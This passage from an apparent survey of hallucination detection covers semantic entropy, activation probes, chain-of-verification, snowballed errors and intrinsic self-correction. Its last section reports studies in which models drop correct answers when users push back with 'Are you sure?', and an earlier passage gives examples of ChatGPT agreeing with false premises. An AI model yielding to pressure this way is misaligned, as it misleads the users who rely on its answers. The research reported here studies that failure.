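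Farquhar and colleagues' method targets errors they call confabulations, which are claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in that they change from one random sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions were identical.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Each model answered every question ten times, plus once at low temperature to produce the answer they marked right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUC of 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, reached 0.69. P(True),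 in which the model rates its own answer, reached 0.70, though it seemed to improve with model size and might catch up in very capable models.

Long answers take more steps to check, because a second biography of the same person may include different facts. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program computed the semantic entropy of those three answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. The average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

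Grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The same mistake can happen with author lists when one answer names every author and another gives only the first author and "et al.".

### Later tests

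Results since 2024 range from better than the original to worse than guessing. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The questions were about the technical documents that define internet protocols, so the team could check every answer. Semantic entropy had the highest AUC, 0.85, followed by SelfCheckGPT at 0.71. The other five, which mostly use the model's probabilities or internal signals from a single answer, scored around 0.5. These scores may overstate how well the top two work, because the team used consistency between answers, along with the documents, to decide which answers were hallucinations.

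Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) got much lower scores in *BEACON*. They put questions from seven existing test sets to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and got an AUC of 0.60 from semantic entropy alone and 0.58 from an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Their labels probably contributed to the low scores. They counted an answer as correct only if its numerical representation was at least 0.85 similar to that of a reference answer, so a right answer in a full sentence could be marked wrong if the reference was one word.

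BEACON itself is a detector that feeds 31 measurements, semantic entropy among them, into a classifier trained on labelled answers. It reached 0.81 on the pooled questions, and Bera and colleagues conclude that no single measure of uncertainty is enough. But the pooled figure is hard to interpret. When they trained and tested the classifier on each set separately, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75, below the pooled result every time. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% in one set to 85% in another, so a classifier trained on all of them can score well partly by recognising which set a question comes from. (The paper also gives a total of 7,617 questions, although the sizes it lists for the seven sets add up to 6,017.)

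BEACON scored lowest on the two sets of questions that matter most for references. It scored 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, where answers have little room to differ. It scored 0.56 on questions with no answer, because Mistral kept inventing answers without any sign of uncertainty. Asking who wrote a paper that doesn't exist is a question of this second kind.

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detectors on still smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Semantic entropy gave higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, the reverse of what a detector should do. Having the model rate its own answer worked best, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a simpler method of comparing samples. Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite order. Cherif's test covered only 600 answers, and models this small may lack the knowledge that makes right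 answers recur.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Semantic entropy, like the indirect question, misses errors that the model repeats consistently. The indirect question missed an invented textbook because GPT-4 kept attributing it to Hillier and Lieberman, and semantic entropy gives ten identical answers a score of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover consistent errors, which can also come from systematic faults in reasoning.

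Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, measured how often wrong answers recur. They asked a version of GPT-3 about 2,000 factual questions, then asked each one again, starting the answer for the model with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Right answers stayed the same 83 to 90% of the time, depending on the phrase and the set of questions, and wrong answers 33 to 48% of the time. A checker that flagged every changed answer would detect 52 to 67% of the wrong ones and wrongly flag 10 to 17% of the right ones. Whether the phrase expressed confidence or doubt made little difference. Most wrong answers to numerical questions changed, which fits the birthday example.

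This experiment used the model's most likely answer each time, so it understates how much answers vary at higher temperatures. But taking more samples helps only if the model has a reasonable chance of giving a different answer. If it gives the same wrong list of authors 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it gives that list 99.9% of the time, they will all agree about 99% of the time.

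Long reasoning can also produce false agreement. Lu and colleagues found cases in which wrong chains of reasoning had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. The model had kept returning to the same false claim while trying to correct it, which made its text less varied.

### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied what happens after a model makes its first false claim in a long answer. That claim becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. Chakrabarti sampled long answers from three families of open models and used Claude with web search to label each factual claim as supported or unsupported.

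In Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. In the version with 0.6 billion parameters, it rose from 63% to about 72%. Chakrabarti's title refers to the relative rise, which is much steeper in the larger model, but the larger model was still far more accurate throughout.

False claims also clustered. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model followed a supported claim with an unsupported one 29% of the time, and an unsupported claim with another 50% of the time. For the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%.

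To explain this, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger reference model. Let p_M be the probability that the model gives to a possible next piece of text and p_O the probability that the reference gives it. Their disagreement is δ = log p_M − log p_O, and averaged over the pieces that the model might write,

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The model's own entropy, its uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word), appears only in the first term on the right. Chakrabarti calls the second term risk, and it can't be measured from the model alone. When a model began its first unsupported claim, its entropy and the variance both jumped. The entropy fell by half within one token, but the square root of the variance took three to five. Chakrabarti infers that the model then continues with little uncertainty on a path that the stronger model would rate as doubtful.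 To test this, he used the stronger model to shrink the variance during writing while leaving the average unchanged, and unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% across six models. This method tests the explanation but isn't a practical remedy, because the stronger model has to run alongside.

He then computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims in four Qwen3 models. For each claim, an NLI model classified 25 other answers to the same prompt by whether they implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy of the answers' distribution across those three groups.

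| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Entropy, first claim in a run of unsupported ones | Entropy, claims that follow it | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on follow-on fabrications than on first fabrications, and follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as common across the four models. The ratio of follow-on to first fabrications was smaller in larger models, falling from six to one in the smallest to about two to one in the largest. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors based on disagreement between samples are weakest on follow-on fabrications, which make up most of the errors.

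The drop is consistent across the four models, but the evidence is limited. All four are modest in size, the reference was a somewhat larger model that makes its own mistakes, and no person checked Claude's labels. The table gives average scores only for false claims. Without the scores for true claims, we can't tell how many follow-on fabrications a detector would miss.

The grouping method may also explain part of the drop. The 25 comparison answers were fresh responses to the original prompt, so they did not contain the first fabrication. If an answer invents a scientist and then a prize for her, the other answers probably won't mention either. The NLI model would then put all 25 in the "neither" group, and the entropy would be 0, the same as for a claim that all 25 support. SelfCheckGPT's question about support would instead score the prize as highly suspicious. Chakrabarti leaves a direct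 comparison of detectors on follow-on claims to future work.

In the biography test of Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt for each new answer included the text written so far, so an earlier fabrication could make the model repeat matching details consistently. Asking about each reference in a new session avoids this, and chain-of-verification separates the check from the draft for a similar reason.

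### Cost, and reading a single answer

Sampling several answers multiplies the computation needed to check a text. Passages in the SelfCheckGPT test averaged eight sentences, so checking one typically took 20 more passages and 160 comparisons. The biography procedure needs 18 new answers for each claim, or about 130 for a typical biography with seven claims, not counting the work of grouping them. Lu and colleagues report that semantic entropy took up to two hours for an input of about a thousand tokens, and days for their whole test.

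A few samples are often enough. SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human scores fell from 0.78 to 0.76 when it used four samples instead of 20. A version of BEACON that calls the model five times scored 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the version that calls it about 30 times. References also take less computation to check than passages, because a list of authors is short. Ten answers for each of 40 references come to 400 lines of text.

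Another way to save work is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect the activations for many answers, label the answers right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. The probe then needs only one answer, and running it adds little to the computation needed to write that answer.

Probes do well on the kind of question they were trained on and often badly elsewhere. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained several on general knowledge and tested them on biomedical questions. They also designed a new probe that first removes from the answer's activations, h_A, the part that points in the same direction as the question's, h_Q:

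v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / |h_Q|²) h_Q

The idea is that the removed part mostly reflects the subject of the question, which changes from one field to another. The table gives AUCs on the biomedical questions. The older probe is SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023. The sampling method is a variant of semantic entropy that needs no training.

| Model | Ten samples | Older probe, trained on biomedical questions | Older probe, trained on general questions | New probe, trained on general questions |
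|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The older probe lost most of its value in the new field, while the new one kept much more. Yao and colleagues emphasise that their probe beats other probes there, but in their results, comparing ten samples did slightly better than any of the transferred probes on all four models. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024, when a classifier trained on a model's final activations did worse on questions that differed from its training examples.

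Invented names are a natural target for probes because a fabricated reference consists largely of names. Chakrabarti cites work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features linked to whether a model refuses a question about a named person or thing or makes up an answer, and by Oscar Obeso and colleagues, who developed probes that look for hallucinated names in long answers as the model writes them. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which developers have for their own models and anyone has for open ones, but users of commercial chatbots do not.

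## Chain-of-verification: drafting questions and answering them separately

In 2023, GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When researchers asked it in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) call the false factorization a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but rejects when asked about it separately.

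"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer is always yes. Another asks whether a given state has ever had a US senator who attended a given college, and the answer is always no. The last lists 12 one-way flights and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another, which is never possible. To justify a wrong answer, a model has to give a false detail, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list.

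ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the problem, and they justified every wrong answer. Researchers took the false detail from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers (of 500) | False details the model then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (97%) |
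| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94%) |
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74%) |

Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes on average and GPT-4 identified 87%. They give ChatGPT 68.6% on the senator questions, but 98 of 153 is 64%, which lowers its average to 66%. The senator questions are the most relevant to checking references because only they tested what the models remembered. The flights were listed in the prompt, and divisibility is a calculation.

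These figures are detection rates, and the study gives no false positive rate. The numbers in the prime set have no factors besides 1 and themselves, so a model that answered no every time it was asked about a possible factor would have scored 100%.

Asking the question separately sometimes produced the same false answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked again in a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917.

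Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But of the 58 errors that GPT-4 still made, 55 contained a false detail that it rejected when asked about it separately. Reasoning first keeps a model from answering yes or no too early, but a mistake in the reasoning can still lead to further false claims.

### The four steps

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned the same observation into a method. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and revises the draft. The model uses no outside source, so this form of chain-of-verification is an unaided check. The paper's running example asks for politicians born in New York City. The table shows what the model receives and writes at each step when it answers the questions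 separately.

| Step | The prompt contains | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | The user's question | A list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg |
| 2. Plan | The user's question and the draft | "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and a similar question for each other name |
| 3. Answer | One question from step 2, without the draft | Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg |
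| 4. Revise | The user's question, the draft, and the questions from step 2 with their answers | A new list with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, without Clinton or Bloomberg |

Most of the prompts also contain a few worked examples of the step. The two mistakes in the draft are easy to understand, since Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was the city's mayor. When a model lists New York politicians, those associations make both names likely. Asking where Bloomberg was born makes the city he governed less relevant.

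In the version for biographies, the prompt for step 4 introduces the model's answers with the words "From another source", even though the same model wrote both the draft and the answers. Presumably the wording encourages the model to weigh the answers against the draft.

### Keeping the draft out of view

A model tends to continue a text in a way that fits what is already there. If the draft says that Bloomberg was born in New York and the model answers the test question with the draft in front of it, it may simply repeat the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four ways of running the check:

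- **Joint.** The model writes the questions and their answers in one go, with the draft in its input.
- **Two-step.** The model plans the questions with the draft in its input, then answers them all from a prompt that contains only the questions.
- **Factored.** The model answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either.
- **Factor and revise.** The model answers as in the factored version. A further prompt for each fact then shows the original statement beside the question and its answer, and the model labels the statement consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. The revision uses these labels.

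A verification question that doesn't quite match the claim can cause a true statement to be flagged as inconsistent. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate an inconsistency with a draft that says the Mexican-American War followed the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They say the check should find a conflict, but both dates are right, because Texas seceded nine years before the United States annexed it.

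### What it did for a model of 2023

The experiments tested Llama 65B, an open model from Meta with 65 billion parameters and no chat training, on four tasks. The first had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", which the team marked against the database Wikidata. The second had 55 harder requests based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The third had 418 factual questions with several short answers each, and the fourth asked the model to write biographies.

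The table gives the share of items that were correct for the lists and F1 for the short answers. F1 combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the model gives. The table gives a FactScore for the biographies, which is an automatic estimate of the percentage of facts that are correct.

| Method | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Short answers (F1) | Biographies (FactScore) |
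|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Every version improved on the draft, and the versions that hid the draft did better than the joint version on all four tasks. There were too few list questions for the small differences between the two-step and factored versions to mean much.

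On the birthplace questions, the two-step check cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. If the revision only deleted names, that is a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, but it is more than a third of them, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

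Llama's error rate on the verification questions helps explain why checking also removes correct names. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. If it gets a birthplace wrong 30% of the time, it will strike out roughly that share of the people who belong on the list. Accuracy matters less for people who don't belong, because any birthplace other than the city in question, even a wrong one, gets the name removed.

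The check removed a smaller share of the correct content from biographies. Factor and revise cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the FactScores gives about 9.3 correct and 7.3 incorrect facts before the check, and 8.8 correct and 3.5 incorrect after it, so the check halved the errors and removed few true statements. The plain factored version left only about 7.5 correct facts and 4.2 incorrect ones. Explicitly comparing each fact with its answer seems to have saved true statements as well as catching false ones.

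With the factored version, Llama gave 46% of the correct answers to the short-answer questions, up from 38%. The revision therefore added correct answers that were missing from the draft, and Llama must have learned them in training, since it used no outside source.

Chain-of-verification also adds computation. With one question per fact, a biography of 17 facts needs at least 37 prompts under factor and revise: one for the draft, one for planning, 17 for the answers, 17 for the comparisons and one for the revision. Many of these can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

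Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared their biographies with published scores for other systems. Llama with chain-of-verification had a FactScore of 71.4 without searching the web, compared with 58.7 for ChatGPT and 61.6 for Perplexity, which does search. But on average, Perplexity's biographies contained 40.8 facts, about 25 of them correct, while Llama's contained fewer than nine correct facts. Perplexity was also more accurate on the rarest facts, though Llama did better on more common ones.

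### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

The wording of the verification questions also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, Dhuliawala and colleagues tried a fixed template that asked whether each item answered the original question, yes-or-no questions that the model wrote itself, and open questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?". In the factored version, 16% of the final items were right with the template, 19% with the yes-or-no questions and 22% with the open questions. In the joint version, the yes-or-no and open questions tied at 15%, so open questions did better than yes-or-no questions only when the model couldn't see its draft.

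The chain-of-verification paper gives examples of ChatGPT's tendency to say yes, which also misled Steven Schwartz about the court cases he cited. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 as the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the hospital in Washington where he was born.

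### Tests on newer models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-verification on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered about 100 questions from each of seven sets, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. On six of the sets, chain-of-verification changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +9.9 percentage points on average. On the other, a set of hard science questions called GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%.

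The GPQA result calls for some caution. GPQA usually offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests something besides missing knowledge, perhaps the format of the models' answers, held them back, and a second pass could have fixed the problem.

Tie and colleagues also collected right and wrong answers from several models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them. Overall, it corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and changed 7.5% of the right ones to wrong ones. The net effect on accuracy depends on how many answers were wrong initially. The last column of the table shows the projected change in Claude's own accuracy if it made both kinds of change to its own answers at the same rates.

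| Questions | Claude's accuracy without checking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

When nearly nine in ten answers are already right, correcting half of the wrong ones while spoiling one in fifteen of the right ones brings almost no net benefit. The same would happen with a reference list from a current model that rarely invents references. A method that revised answers using search results spoiled fewer right answers, 4.5% overall.

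These results may also understate what the method can do, because Tie and colleagues seem to have tested the joint version, which answers the verification questions with the draft in view and was the weakest version in 2023. On the mathematics problems where they measured tokens and model calls, chain-of-verification made only one call per question, though it used about two and a half times as many tokens as a plain answer.

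DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gained little from any check that used no outside source. They attribute this to such models already checking themselves as they work. But a reasoning model does this within a single chain of text, where its earlier steps remain in its context and can reinforce a mistake, as Lu and colleagues found.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for snowballing in two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model. They gave the models 2,500 questions, had a much larger model find the step where each incorrect answer went wrong, and turned any false fact in that step into a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the cases with hallucinations. The reasoning model was more accurate and made fewer errors from missing knowledge,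 but errors about facts it could state correctly when asked separately remained common.

The 70% probably somewhat overstates the earlier text's effect on the model. Hu and colleagues selected steps that the model had got wrong, and it would get some of those right on any second attempt, even with the same text in front of it. Their questions also came from a collection they used for mathematical training, where a model can often work out a fact that it would otherwise have to remember.

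Hiding the conversation but leaving the draft in view helps much less. The model is then reviewing a text that contains the false claim, which is a different task from answering a question that doesn't mention it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model review finished work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, and reported an advantage over review in the same session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data, which covered 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, and found F1 scores of 28.6% for a new session and 27.1% for the same session, a difference that was not statistically significant.

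### Training a model to do the check itself

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) tried to train small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to do this check routinely. For each training question, the model wrote an answer and a larger model wrote a question to probe it. The small model answered the probe without seeing its first answer, then answered the original question again with the probe and its answer to the probe in view. A judge checked whether the two answers to the original question agreed. If they did, the training example taught the model to give its answer, and if they didn't, to decline.

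The examples have to contain false answers, which the model could learn as facts. The team therefore left the false parts out of the training signal, so the model received them as input but was not rewarded for reproducing them.

For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, wrong answers to trivia questions fell from 22.0% to 10.0%, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. The model declined to answer the rest. Comparing several sampled answers and declining when they disagreed did nearly as well on this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% right, but it needs the extra samples for every question. On some smaller models, that approach did much worse and rejected most of the correct answers.

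Once trained, the model writes all the stages in one output, so its draft is still in context when it answers the probe. Training therefore has to teach it to answer independently of the draft, which separate prompts allow automatically. What it learns also seems to be specific to the model, as examples of what one model doesn't know do little to help another recognise its own gaps. Gemma declined only 1.5% of the questions after training on examples made by a Qwen model of similar size, compared with about 15% after training on its own examples.

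The gain was smaller on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, updated in November 2025. Of the questions Gemma answered, the share it got right rose from 50% to 56%. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so it can't have learned about later events, and the check did not lead it to decline most of the questions it got wrong.

### Applied to references

None of these tests used references. In the nearest recent result, *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that references from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were easier to verify when the model ran at a higher reasoning effort. That comparison changes how long the model reasons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding a draft.

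Still, it is fairly clear how the method would work on a reference list. For each work, the model would plan a question about who wrote it and answer it in a new session. This is the indirect question, but the model asks it only once and compares the answer with the draft instead of with other answers, so it can also expose a wrong author on a real paper.

The last step, revision, is riskier for references than for lists of politicians. If the answers disagree about who wrote an invented paper, the model should delete the reference, but when asked for a corrected version it might just swap in the new authors. The reference would still be false, but it would have passed a check. Stopping after step 3 and showing the user the disagreement would be safer.

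Chain-of-verification can recover a fact the model learned but didn't use in the draft, as it did with Bloomberg's birthplace, but not one the model never learned. Like the indirect question, it would pass an invented title that the model always credits to the same authors, and it could reject a genuine paper published after the training cutoff.

Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's knowledge limits what the method can achieve. They suggest complementing it with outside tools, for example by searching for the answers in step 3 instead of asking the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such a system, which answers each test question from retrieved documents, fetches more when its confidence in an answer is low, and flags claims it still can't verify so that the user can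 judge them.

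## Asking for a second look, from the same model or another one

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask it to check again. Asking it to "please double-check these references" gives the model no new information and, unlike the better versions of chain-of-verification, leaves the whole draft in view. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's attempt to fix its first answer using only what it learned in training, with no feedback from people, other models or tools. They also ask why a model that can give the right answer on review didn't give it at the start.

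### Reviewing without the answer key

Their test used three prompts. The model answered a question, received an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again using its review. A further round repeated the review and the new answer. The questions came from three existing sets: school arithmetic problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and general knowledge questions that the model had to answer from memory.

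Earlier studies had reported gains of about 7 points on the arithmetic questions and 15 on the common-sense questions. But those studies had checked every answer against the answer key and stopped asking the model to revise once it was right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Model | First answer | Two rounds at most, stopping at a right answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
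|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Common sense | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Common sense | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| General knowledge | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Stopping at a right answer prevents the model from changing it later, so accuracy can only go up. It also reveals when an answer was wrong, because the model has to continue only in that case. The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who got 75.8% right at first and then guessed at random among the untried options would, on average, find half of the missing answers in two attempts, reaching 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so most of its gain required no ability to spot errors.

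As with chain-of-verification, a model that is usually right has little to gain from a review. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − as

which is positive only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-4's 95.5% on arithmetic, the review would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The answer key sets s to zero.

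When asked to review its answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of those to the arithmetic problems, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong one right. It changed far more answers on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options there are usually somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards another option. They also tried three wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one stating that the model's answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Accuracy fell with all three, by 0.5 to 9.5 points for GPT-4 Turbo.

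Some of the earlier gains from self-review depended on an unclear first prompt. In one test, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and reviewing its own drafts raised the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all the words. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, a model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1%.

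### The case for self-correction, and what counts as a fair test

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the prompts and the sampling instead. A phrase like "find problems" suggests to the model that there are some. They wrote a neutral version, which asks the model to verify whether its response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question", and compared it with the wording used by Huang and colleagues and with a version that asks whether the answer is correct or incorrect. They set the temperature to zero throughout. These are the average percentages of correct answers over six sets of questions:

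| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The neutral prompt raised accuracy for every model, by between half a point and a little over one point. GPT-3.5 got just one more of the 1,221 common-sense questions right. Some gains were larger. GPT-3.5 went from 31 to 47 right answers on 100 general knowledge questions, and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters went from 74.5% to 88.6% on arithmetic. But the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 85.2% with its first answers, so something other than ability had probably held the larger model back.

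Their argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model decides whether its first answer stands. If it gives "yes, correct" a probability α at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

A model that assigns a 70% probability to the verdict "correct" will give the opposite verdict 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and almost never near zero. These random reversals lower accuracy whenever the model's preferred verdict is right more often than chance. They can't fully explain the results of Huang and colleagues, who ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero and still saw accuracy fall.

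A comparison by Liu and colleagues largely explains why the right answer didn't come first. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on the common-sense questions when it answered without writing out its reasoning. A review in which it reasoned before giving a verdict raised the score to 75.92%. It got the same score when it reasoned from the start with no review, so the review was an indirect way of getting the model to think step by step.

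So the two groups of papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Asking for a second look helps a little when the request is carefully worded and does real harm when it is badly worded.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that much of the disagreement over self-correction came from unfair tests. To show that a model can correct itself without outside help, they say, a study must start from the best first answers the model can give, using a prompt as detailed as the review prompt, and must not use the answer key. Several well-known positive results don't meet one of these conditions. One study, for example, gave the model worked examples with wrong labels, but only when it was producing its first answers. A study that claims the final answers are better than those from other methods must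 also compare them with answers from a method that uses as much computation, such as a majority vote over several samples.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown a model correcting itself in general tasks using its own feedback. Models revise well when the feedback is reliable, but they struggle to produce reliable feedback. Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks whose answers can be split into parts that are easier to check than to produce, such as the list of politicians in the chain-of-verification experiments. A reference list can be split in the same way. "Check this list" is a poor request partly because it leaves the splitting to the model.

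### "Are you sure?"

Most users ask "Are you sure?" instead of writing a careful review prompt. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured how models respond. They gave ten models questions from seven sets, including science, logical fallacies, misconceptions and law. After a model answered, a simulated user challenged it with one of five phrases, and if the reply was too vague to classify, the user asked for a final answer. The team left out any set on which a model did little better than guessing, since it had little accuracy to lose.

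In 67,640 such conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The wording of the challenge made a large difference.

| The user's challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
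| The user disagrees and claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| The user says a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

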